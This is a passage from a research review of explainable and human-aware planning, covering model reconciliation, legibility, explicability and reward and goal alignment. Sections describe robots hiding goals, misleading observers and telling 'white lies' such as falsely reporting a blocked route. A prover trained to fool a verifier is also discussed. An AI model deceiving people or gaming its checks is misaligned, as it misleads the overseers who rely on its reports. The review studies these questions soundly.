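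A faster version replaces the optimality test with three simpler checks. First, the plan must work in the updated model. Second, either its cost must be lower than before the update, or the plan the person expected must no longer work. Third, every action in the plan must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. These checks do not guarantee a complete explanation. In two of the delivery problems, the faster version stopped after three changes, although a complete explanation needed five.

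### What people did with the explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019 conference on Human-Robot Interaction, or HRI) reports two studies with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The 2021 journal article presents the same data.

In the first study, students played the robot. For each of the robot's 12 plans, they saw the plan, the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Of the 22 people in the final sample, 12 had no further instructions and most often marked every difference, although the researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details. The other 10 were asked to use as little information as possible and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

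Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient. Some added written comments, such as comparing the plan's cost with that of another route. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites this line of research as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural way to explain classical plans.

 The first study is weak support for that, because the researchers had told everyone to explain by marking the map.

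In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw an outdated map and a plan from the robot, and had to say whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. Before answering, they could give up 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. Those who requested one judged the plan correctly in the overwhelming majority of cases. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

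However, everyone who asked about a plan that looked suboptimal received some kind of map correction, and nobody received another kind of explanation, such as an account of the planner's reasoning. The study therefore shows that people can use map corrections, but not that these work better than other explanations.

People also asked for explanations at the wrong times, by the theory's standard. They did not ask in about 40% of cases where the plan was suboptimal on their map and so needed explaining, and they did ask in about a third of cases where it was already optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the game, which threatened a penalty of 400 points for approving a plan that could not work. They think the missing requests probably reflect the limits of human reasoning. The scoring supports this, because a right answer was worth 70 points more than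 a wrong one, and a request only had to raise the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who did not ask probably had not noticed the better route, although some may have trusted the robot.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic method assumes that the robot knows what the person believes, that they both describe the task in the same terms, and that the person can find the best plan in their own model. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

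Suppose the robot does not know whether the commander has heard about the short cut on route C. It then has two candidate models of what the commander believes, and "A is blocked" is a complete explanation in only one of them. A conformant explanation is a single set of changes that works in every candidate model. Here the robot would have to tell the commander that A is blocked and C is locked. The robot could also ask whether the commander knows about the short cut, and mention the lock only if the answer is yes. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation.

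The algorithm checks all the candidates together by building two models. In one, every uncertain statement makes the task as easy as possible, and in the other, every one makes it as hard as possible. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is optimal in all the models between them. With 16 candidates, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for separate searches. The same technique can produce one explanation for several listeners with different beliefs.

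Sreedharan and colleagues tested conformant and conditional explanations on standard planning problems with simulated listeners. They left these explanations out of the user studies, reasoning that the person ends up receiving the same kind of correction. This leaves open how people react to being asked questions or hearing things they already know. Another version drops the explicit mental model and learns from interaction which explanations people find satisfactory. Researchers have tested this version on people in a warehouse scenario.

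Differences in vocabulary are harder to handle. One extension covers listeners who have a coarser version of the robot's model that lacks some of its facts. The robot must introduce a missing fact before using it in an explanation. User studies of this approach have used delivery and travel scenarios. The approach still requires the robot to have a symbolic model from which facts can be removed.

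For listeners who do not reason perfectly, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting an explanation once the plan's cost is within a margin δ of the optimum. A commander who overlooks differences of up to 3 units would need no explanation for route B, which looks only 3 units worse than A. The user studies did not test this margin, and the right value presumably varies from person to person.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* casts doubt on the need for optimal plans more generally. Hybrid systems combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. Finding an optimal plan for them is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. An explanation method that has to test for optimality therefore cannot work on hybrid systems without changes.

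### Versions that use language models

A language model can infer a person's beliefs from what they say, so recent versions no longer need a formal model of those beliefs. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption that the person is the one who needs correcting. The robot plans with a PDDL model, and a conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. The language model then decides whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. If the robot is missing it, the robot updates its model. Otherwise, the robot tells the person the fact.

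Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but report no results. Each would start with correct but incomplete information, so neither would face the commander's harder task of giving up a false belief.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system at the German Aerospace Center for a robot arm on a wheelchair. A user might ask why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup". The language model matches the phrase to the robot's symbol for a green mug and then checks several possible causes in turn:

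- The robot does not know this kind of object.
- It knows the object but has not detected one in the room.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but a precondition is false.

The system also checks whether the robot can do what the user asked. If the robot replies that it cannot open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can say that the door is closed, and the system corrects the robot's record. When the user and the robot disagree, this system treats the user as correct, whereas the 2017 method treated the robot's model, M^R, as correct.

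Besch and colleagues demonstrated the system on the real robot and tested it on 40 recorded or staged situations, each run three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to detect an object, and 79% of the cases with an unmet precondition. Many of the errors came from names that are hard to read as English. For example, the robot's symbol for a kitchen cabinet was the IKEA product name "bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised the score to 92%. A model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse, so the explanations depended on the robot's own records. The researchers gave the commands themselves and left a user study for future work.

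This system explains why an action is unavailable, which is simpler than explaining why a whole plan is best, as the original method does. It leaves explanations of whole plans to later work. It also still needs a symbolic description of the robot's beliefs, M^R, with named objects and PDDL preconditions. The language model replaces only the formal description of the person's beliefs.

### Explaining rewards and "bidirectional" alignment

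The alignment research closest to model reconciliation is Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah's work on explaining reward functions. Sanneman's talk *Transparent Value Alignment* (2024), based on her doctoral research, starts from the problem that people often cannot write down their objectives completely and accurately. A machine can try to infer them from interaction instead, but the person then needs to know what it has inferred. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a machine more efficiently if they can see where its understanding of the reward falls short.

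Sanneman and Shah distinguish two main ways to explain a reward to a person. One is to describe it directly, for instance by listing the weights it gives to speed and to avoiding rubble. The other is to show behaviour that the reward produces and let the person infer the reward from it. They also propose ways to measure how well people understand a reward, and an experiment to compare the techniques. They cite the 2019 user studies of model reconciliation, which is at least one direct link between human-aware planning and research on value alignment.

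The two methods differ in whether the person or the robot is supposed to change. Model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct and changes the person's beliefs to match it. This is reasonable when they disagree about the map, since the robot is inside the building, but less reasonable when they disagree about the goal. Suppose the robot has misheard the instruction and is heading for the wrong room. In model reconciliation, the statement "my goal is the other room" would count as a complete explanation, because it would make the robot's plan optimal in the commander's updated model. For Sanneman and Shah, the same statement would be useful because it lets the commander correct the robot.

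Alignment researchers have also arrived at the idea of changing people's beliefs, independently of planning research. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews 411 papers selected from more than 34,000 published between 2019 and January 2024. It argues that alignment research concentrates too much on fitting AI to people and should also study how people understand and adapt to AI. One of its categories, "Updating Human Mental Model of AI", could also describe model reconciliation.

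Shen and colleagues, however, describe the category as adjusting people's confidence in a system to its abilities and track record. For the rescue robot, this would mean telling the commander how often the robot chooses a good route. That would help the commander decide whether to trust the robot, but would not reveal that A is blocked.

None of the works in the review's reference list is about model reconciliation, most likely because of where the team searched. They searched conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, and added papers from two AI ethics conferences, but they did not search ICAPS, AAAI, IJCAI or HRI, where most of the research on model reconciliation appeared. Their search terms included "explain" and "human", so some of these papers would probably have passed the first filter if the search had covered those conferences. The omission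 therefore does not show that the team considered the idea and found it unhelpful.

### What a trained network would have to supply

Model reconciliation takes three things from the robot's model, M^R: a list of possible corrections, a guarantee that each correction is true in M^R, and a guarantee that the plan is optimal in M^R. A network's weights don't directly provide any of these.

The corrections must use terms that a person understands and that correspond to something in the network, and finding such terms is a research problem of its own. Even then, a true and complete explanation could mislead. Suppose a trained robot takes route B because routes like it were usually open in training. It tells the commander that route A is blocked, which is true. This correction makes B optimal on the commander's map, so it meets every condition for a complete explanation. But it could mislead the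 commander about why the robot chose B, because the robot would have taken B even if A had been clear.

This cannot happen with a planner that finds optimal plans, because it would switch to A as soon as someone added clear-A to its model. For a trained network, an explanation would also have to meet the condition that changing the fact changes the behaviour. An engineer could test this on a language model agent by editing the description of the building and running the agent again. The number of descriptions to try doubles with each added fact, from eight for three facts to 1,024 for ten. Each description may need several runs, because the same input can produce different actions.

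Suppose the trained robot clears the rubble and takes route A, at a cost of 10. No set of true statements about the building will make this plan look optimal, because route B costs 7 in the real building as well. A complete explanation is therefore no longer guaranteed to exist. Either the robot has made a mistake, or its training has given it a preference that is not in the commander's model, such as a reward for clearing rubble. In the second case, the explanation has to describe that preference, and the commander may well decide to correct the robot after hearing it.

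## Behaving as people expect

The robot can clear the rubble and take route A, as the commander expects, which avoids the commander's objection without correcting the map. Planning researchers call behaviour explicable if it fits what an observer's mental model leads them to expect. Two related measures come from research on robot motion. A movement is legible if an observer can quickly infer its goal, and predictable if an observer who already knows the goal can foresee it. All three depend on the observer, so a robot needs some model of the observer to calculate them.

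### Inferring the goal and foreseeing the path

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making the goal clear, although roboticists had tended to assume that the first would achieve the second. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from watching it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the text.

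Both measures use a cost C, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a complete path ξ is

exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility, the observer has seen the robot move from its start S to a point Q, and estimates how probable each goal G is:

P(G | ξ_{S→Q}) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_{S→Q}] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

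V_G(X) is the lowest cost of getting from X to G. The fraction compares the lowest cost of reaching G by continuing the path so far with the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose the rescue robot could be heading for either of two rooms, each 4 units from the entrance, and both seem equally likely to an observer. The main corridor leads to both, so after the robot has gone 1 unit along it, each room is 3 units away and still has a probability of 0.5. After 1 unit along a side passage, the left-hand room is 3.2 units away and the right-hand room is 4.2, so the observer will give the left-hand room a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. For a robot going to the left-hand room, the side passage is therefore more legible, but the main corridor is more predictable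 because the whole trip is 4 units that way and 4.2 by the side passage.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two measures by showing 432 people, recruited online, videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. The legible movements helped people identify the goal. They averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable movements and 2.5 for random guessing. The predictable movements matched people's expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, they got five different answers, so no single C described what people expected of this robot. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

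Legibility also has a limit. A robot that maximises the score without restriction swings ever further from the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost C of the path and tried seven different caps. Legibility increased as the cap was raised to a moderate level, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate version, and more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

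### Distance from the expected plan

People mostly expect a moving hand to go straight to its target. They have no such simple rule for a whole task, such as delivering parcels in an office. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed that the robot should look for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_h)

where π_h is the plan the person expects and α is the weight on the difference between the two plans.

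Zhang and colleagues collected labeled example plans instead of writing down the person's mental model. Each action was labeled with the task it seemed to serve, or left unlabeled if it seemed to serve none. A statistical model learned to predict these labels for new plans, and a plan's explicability score was the share of its actions that received a label. In one test, a robot built towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and hard for it to lift. The plan that took the least effort could therefore include extra steps for no visible reason. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot and saw a purpose in 78% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97% of those in the explicable plans. In separate simulations, a planner that tried to make its next task foreseeable produced plans about 6.5% longer on average.

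Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used an explicit M^R_h. They compared the robot's plan with the closest of the optimal plans in that model. One of their three distances looks only at which actions the plans contain:

1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π_h)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π_h)|

This ignores the order of actions, which can matter a great deal. A self-driving car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first. The other two distances therefore compare how one action makes the next possible and which states the plans pass through. A regression model trained on people's ratings combines the three distances.

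Kulkarni and colleagues built M^R_h for the car from a questionnaire answered by 20 licensed drivers, all of whom expected a signal before a lane change. People rated the explicable plan higher than the lowest-cost plan in all 13 test problems, including seven where the explicable plan had a higher cost. In a second set of tests, a delivery robot had to make separate trips for drinks and electronic devices to meet people's expectations.

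### One observer for all three measures

Research on explicability usually assumed that the observer had a single model of the robot. Research on legibility assumed that the observer had several possible goals in mind for the robot, one of which was correct. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derived explicability, legibility and predictability from one account of the observer.

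In this account, the observer considers several models of the robot, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule while watching. A common assumption is that the probability of a behaviour τ in a model M falls exponentially with its cost, P(τ | M) ∝ exp(−βC(τ)). The number β sets how strictly the observer expects the cheapest option. One further model, M⁰, stands for "something I had not thought of" and makes every behaviour equally likely. Once the observer has seen the first part of the behaviour, τ_pre, the measures are, up to a constant factor:

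- Explicability is 1 − P(M⁰ | τ_pre), the probability that one of the observer's explicit models is right.
- Legibility is the total probability of the explicit models that are right about a particular feature, such as the goal.
- Predictability is P(τ_post | τ_pre), the probability that the observer gives to what the robot will in fact do next.

Suppose the commander starts 90% sure of the map and gives M⁰ the other 10%, and let β be 1. On the commander's map, route A costs 4, B costs 7 and C costs 12.

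| Route taken | Probability according to the map | Probability according to M⁰ | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.952 | 0.333 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.0003 | 0.333 | 0.01 |

After seeing the robot take B, the commander is only 56% sure of the map. Without M⁰, the commander would have just one model and would stay 100% sure of it whatever the robot did, so no behaviour could count as inexplicable.

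M⁰ also corrects the definition of legibility. Without it, an absurdly roundabout path to the true goal would count as legible as long as it was even more absurd for every other goal. M⁰ lets the observer conclude that none of the goals fits, as Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did when they saw the most exaggerated movement. Inexplicable behaviour therefore cannot be legible, because the models with the right goal are among those that count towards explicability.

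Predictability is less closely tied to the other two. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of an office robot that cannot go back the way it came. Its first five steps make no sense for any goal the observer has in mind, but they leave one obvious way to continue. From then on the robot is predictable, although neither explicable nor legible. Sreedharan and colleagues had run only preliminary user studies when the 2021 paper appeared, so the paper supports the framework mainly by showing that it reproduces earlier definitions.

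### What it costs the rescue robot to conform

Suppose the commander can see which route the robot takes but not what it does along the way. Route A then takes 10 units of effort and does not surprise the commander. Route B takes 7, but on the commander's map it is 3 units worse than the best route. If *w* is the weight on each unit of surprise, the robot should compare 10 with 7 + 3*w*. It should choose A when *w* is greater than 1, meaning that a unit of surprise matters more than a unit of the robot's effort.

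The robot can also take B and explain that A is blocked. If *e* is the price of saying so, it has three options:

| Choice | Robot's cost | Surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, say nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take B, say nothing | 7 | 3 | 7 + 3*w* |
| Take B, say that A is blocked | 7 | 0 | 7 + *e* |

Route A is now best only if *w* is greater than 1 and *e* is greater than 3. Sending a one-sentence explanation will usually take less effort than clearing rubble. But Kulkarni and colleagues point out that explanations take up a person's attention, which may be scarce in an emergency, and that the robot may be unable to send them.

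*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) combines the two approaches in one search. The planner chooses a plan and an explanation together, so that the plan is optimal in the person's model after the explanation. It minimises the number of corrections in the explanation plus α times the extra cost of the plan to the robot. For the rescue robot, A without an explanation scores 3α and B with one correction scores 1, so the planner chooses B if α is greater than 1/3. In a larger building, the best answer may be a mixture, such as telling the commander about one blocked corridor and accepting a small detour elsewhere to avoid a second explanation.

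Once the robot has cleared the rubble, each trip by route A has a cost of 4, so the total cost of *n* trips is 6 + 4*n* by A and 7*n* by B. From the third trip onwards, A has the lower total cost, and it is also the route the commander expects. Sreedharan and colleagues likewise suggest designing the robot's surroundings so that the behaviour people expect is easy for it. They also cite the hypothesis that people are less surprised when they see the same odd behaviour again, which would make B more attractive over time.

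### Hiding goals and misleading people

A robot can use the same calculation to reveal its goal or to hide it. Zhang and colleagues suggested minimising their own measures in military planning to confuse an enemy, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. In the Bayesian account, behaviour becomes more deceptive as P(M^R | τ_pre), the probability the observer assigns to the robot's real model, falls. Obfuscation, which leaves the observer unsure without suggesting anything false, corresponds to high entropy in the observer's beliefs.

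In the building with two rooms, a robot heading for the left-hand room can stay in the main corridor. The observer then still gives each room a probability of 0.5, an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.84 bits if the robot takes the left-hand side passage. If there is a matching passage on the right, the robot can mislead the observer by entering that one first. This lowers the observer's probability for the true goal to 0.27 and lengthens the trip from 4 units to 5.2. If two observers can see different parts of the building, the robot may be able to inform a colleague and confuse an opponent with one plan.

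Explicable behaviour can also score as deceptive. The commander's map is wrong, so M^R is not among the commander's models and has a probability of 0. That probability stays at 0 if the robot takes route A to avoid surprising the commander. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this might be called a white lie, since its only purpose is to make the interaction easier. In a stricter version, which they call a lie by omission, the robot picks whichever of its own optimal plans is closest to what the person expects. Route B is the rescue robot's only optimal plan, so under the stricter rule it would have to take B.

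A robot can also lie in words, by giving the commander a false correction to the map. Suppose the robot has taken A and the commander learns that it spent 6 units clearing rubble. On the corrected map, A takes 10 units and B would have taken 7. If the robot also falsely says that B is blocked, the only alternative appears to be C at 12, so A looks optimal.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked whether a machine may mislead a person for the good of the team. They put the question to people in a thought experiment and compared the problem with what doctors tell their patients. In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues leave open whether people want machines to tell white lies, but they argue that designers should build systems that understand people's mental models without exploiting them to cause harm. That rules out malicious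 deception but doesn't settle the case of the commander. A robot may lie about route B just to save time, and the lie may lead the commander to send a second team the long way round.

### Legibility in language models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses "legibility" for a property of text. It calls a solution legible if people accept it when it is correct and are not fooled by similar-looking wrong solutions. The paper cites Dragan and colleagues (2013) for the older meaning, but its mathematics comes from research on interactive proofs.

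When researchers trained a language model on primary-school mathematics for correct answers alone, it got better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

The remedy uses two models of different sizes. A large prover writes solutions, and a small verifier estimates whether each one is correct. Training goes in rounds:

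1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover gets one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for an incorrect solution that does.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next set of examples, so that it learns to catch them.

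Over the training rounds, people checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these were as easy to check as the solutions the model wrote before this training, and far more of them were correct. People also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues had not expected solutions that were easier for a small model to check to be easier for people too.

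Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, possibly because a verifier that weak cannot check the work at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the answers were good but hard for people to follow.

Training the prover to write legible solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, since the prover solved about 60% of the problems and a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Following a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues, they train a solver to get the right answer, and a separate translator then rewrites the solution for the verifier and must keep the answer. In tests with much smaller models,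 the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in roughly the older way 22.3%.

This removes almost all of the tax. Kim and Lee observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They also note that their version of the older prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The reader now gets a text that the translator wrote after the solver had finished, so it may not show how the solver found the answer. Ordinary reasoning traces also have this problem.

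Both kinds of legibility require behavior that a weaker observer can follow. Dragan's observer has to infer a robot's goal without seeing it, whereas OpenAI's verifier has to judge whether a solution is right when it could not solve the problem unaided. Dragan's work also describes the observer explicitly, with a formula that specifies which goals the observer considers and what cost the observer assigns to each path. A verifier turns a solution into a score, and nobody can tell from it which false belief made a reader reject a correct step. A planner with M^R_h could correct that belief and would give a different explanation to somebody who did not hold it, whereas prover-verifier training is meant to produce one style of solution for everyone.

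### Looking right and being right

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train policies that match people's expectations. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Ze Gong and Yu Zhang, who had led the early work on explicable plans, considered an agent that does not know what a person wants or how that person thinks the world works. The agent learns a second reward from the person's feedback on its behaviour and adds it to the reward for the task. In navigation problems with simulated people and a driving task with real people, Gong and Zhang found that the agents could balance task performance against people's expectations.

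This version works for a learned policy and needs no symbolic model. But the second reward combines two things that M^R_h keeps separate from the person's own goals. If the commander penalizes the robot for taking B, the robot learns that B is unwelcome but not that the commander thinks A is clear, so it may keep avoiding B after somebody has corrected the map.

One objection to all these methods is that rewarding a system for meeting expectations rewards it for looking right, whether or not it is. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Repeating the process made most verifiers harder to fool. But in another pilot study, which had design flaws, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

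None of the main methods rewards appearance alone. Zhang's formula includes the plan's real cost, and the planner accepts only plans that reach the goal in M^R. The rescue robot never takes route C, however large *w* becomes, because the door is locked. Prover-verifier training checks solutions against known answers, so a wrong solution in the helpful role gets no reward for being convincing. The sneaky role is used to find solutions that only look right, so that the verifier can learn to reject them.

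People's expectations can also contain information that the robot lacks. The delivery robot's optimal plan was to carry drinks and electronic devices on the same tray, where a cup could tip over. The model of people's expectations penalised that plan because it was risky. The expected behaviour was arguably better than the robot's optimal plan.

The strength of this reply depends on how well the result can be checked independently. A planner gets this check from M^R, and a prover gets it from a list of correct answers. For most of what people ask of a language model, developers have neither. Kirchner and colleagues left such tasks to future work and suggested that a verifier might have to rely on signals such as how consistent and convincing the answers are. If developers rewarded convincingness without known answers, the objection would fully apply again.

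## Objectives stated under false beliefs

So far the commander's instruction has correctly named the room the robot should reach, and the outdated map has affected only the route the commander expected. But people also rely on their beliefs when they decide what to ask for. A commander who thinks every route passes the first-aid post will not tell the robot to go there, and one who thinks every corridor is dry will not mention water. If the belief is false, the instruction can fail to express what the commander wants, even though the commander knows exactly what that is.

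Alignment researchers explain such failures by assuming that the person has a true reward, which the machine has to infer. Planning researchers instead assume that the person has expectations about the outcome and writes a reward that would meet them if the person's beliefs about the world were correct.

### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined value alignment as a game between a human H and a robot R:

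M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, and γ is the discount factor. A parameter θ in the set Θ describes what the human wants, and the reward R depends on it. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. At every step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Only the human knows θ. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward while learning what it is, so it has no separate objective that could be wrong.

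Earlier methods inferred a person's reward from their behavior, assuming that they acted as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that people can get more reward by choosing actions that teach the robot what they value. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human acting alone would make two staples. A robot that sees this will conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot will then make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

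The game is easier to solve than most games with hidden information because θ is the only information the players do not share. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the human's full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works for humans who do not choose perfectly.

This assumption rules out the commander's mistake. The commander would see the rubble on route A, because both players see the same state and the same T governs what their actions do. Research on mistakes within this framework has looked at the robot's mistakes about the person. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a human who is teaching, paired with a robot that takes behaviour literally, does better than a human who is not teaching, paired with a robot that assumes they are. The human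 is not wrong about the world in either pair.

### Reading a reward in the world it was written for

A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, did allow for a difference between the world the designer has in mind and the one the robot enters. The designer writes a proxy reward for a world model M̃, and the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward instead of following it literally. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in M̃:

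P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*ᵀ φ(ξ) ] )

Here w̃ and w\* are the weights of the proxy and the true reward. The path ξ is one the robot might take in M̃ if it followed the proxy, and φ(ξ) counts features of that path, such as the number of steps on grass. A larger β means a better designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the commander writes a reward that penalises distance and does not mention water, because every corridor on the map is dry. Any weight on water would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the reward gives the robot no evidence about the weight. A robot that initially considered weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely therefore still does. Their average is 0, so if it maximises expected reward, it will go through a flooded corridor to save 3 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst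 plausible weight instead, which here is −10, so it avoids the flooded corridor.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test world also had 5% lava. In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical sensor readings for each cell. A robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered the lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in the designer's world gave conflicting readings in the test world, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

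Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer questions would be important in later work. They simulated the designer and left studies with people for the future.

M̃ plays much the same role as M^R_h, the person's model of the robot and its situation, so the method represents one kind of false belief. But it assumes that a single true reward holds in both worlds and that the designer "knows implicitly" what that reward is (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018).

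### Recovering a goal from a plan that cannot work

Researchers often blame misspecified objectives on the difficulty of writing rewards. In *Goal Alignment* (2024), Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University avoided that difficulty by using classical planning, where the objective is only a list of facts. They found that people could still specify the wrong objective, because they choose the facts based on a model of the robot that may be false.

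A stated goal G^H is misaligned with the true goal G\* if some plan achieves all of G^H in the robot's model but not all of G\*. For example, a user who wants tea made with good leaves asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder and climb it to take down the good leaves, but the robot cannot climb ladders.

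The plan is useless as an instruction but useful as evidence. The robot can simulate it in the user's model, with initial state I^H and domain D^H, to find out what the user expects to be true at the end. If the user's plan is π^H and T(π^H, I^H, D^H) is the state it would produce, then

G^H ⊆ G\* ⊆ T(π^H, I^H, D^H)

The true goal contains at least what the user asked for and at most what the user thinks the plan would achieve. If the robot can achieve everything the user expects, it doesn't have to ask anything. Here it can't, because the user expects the final state to include having used the ladder. It therefore asks about individual facts, such as whether the user minds if it doesn't use the ladder. If the user doesn't mind, the robot can plan for everything else, including the good leaves.

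To choose its questions well, the robot estimates how likely each fact *f* is to be part of the goal:

p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp( −β · | C(π^H) − C(π\*_f) | )

C(π^H) is the length of the user's plan, and C(π\*_f) is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves the stated goal and *f*. Suppose the user's plan has seven steps, although three would be enough to make tea. If making tea with good leaves takes seven steps in the user's model, wanting good leaves explains the extra four, so the robot gives this fact a high probability. The robot also considers how much the user's answer would help it decide whether the goal is achievable. It stops asking when it has a plan that is certain to satisfy the user, or when it knows none exists.

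Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions. They created false beliefs by deleting random preconditions and effects from the user's model, and removed one fact from each goal. In 13 problems the robot didn't need to ask any questions, while asking about every candidate would have taken between 13 and 69 questions. In Blocksworld the method saved few questions. For example, the robot asked 6.4 questions on average where there were 7 candidates.

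When the robot asked no questions, it could reproduce everything the user expected, so the user's mistakes did no significant harm. The savings therefore depend heavily on how harmful the randomly generated mistakes were. The robot also knew the user's model exactly and always got correct answers.

### Expectations instead of a true reward

In that paper the person still has a true goal, G\*. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, moved to Markov decision processes and dropped the idea of a true reward. Both papers start from the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posed, so here planning researchers took the question from alignment research and gave a different answer.

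They call everything in the decision process except the reward the domain. D^H is the domain as the person believes it to be, and D^R is the one the robot uses. Their main definitions are:

- An expectation set is a list of conditions ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each condition limits how often the robot visits those states. For example, ⟨{flooded corridor}, =, 0⟩ means never, and ⟨{room}, >, 0⟩ means at least sometimes.
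- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in D^H.
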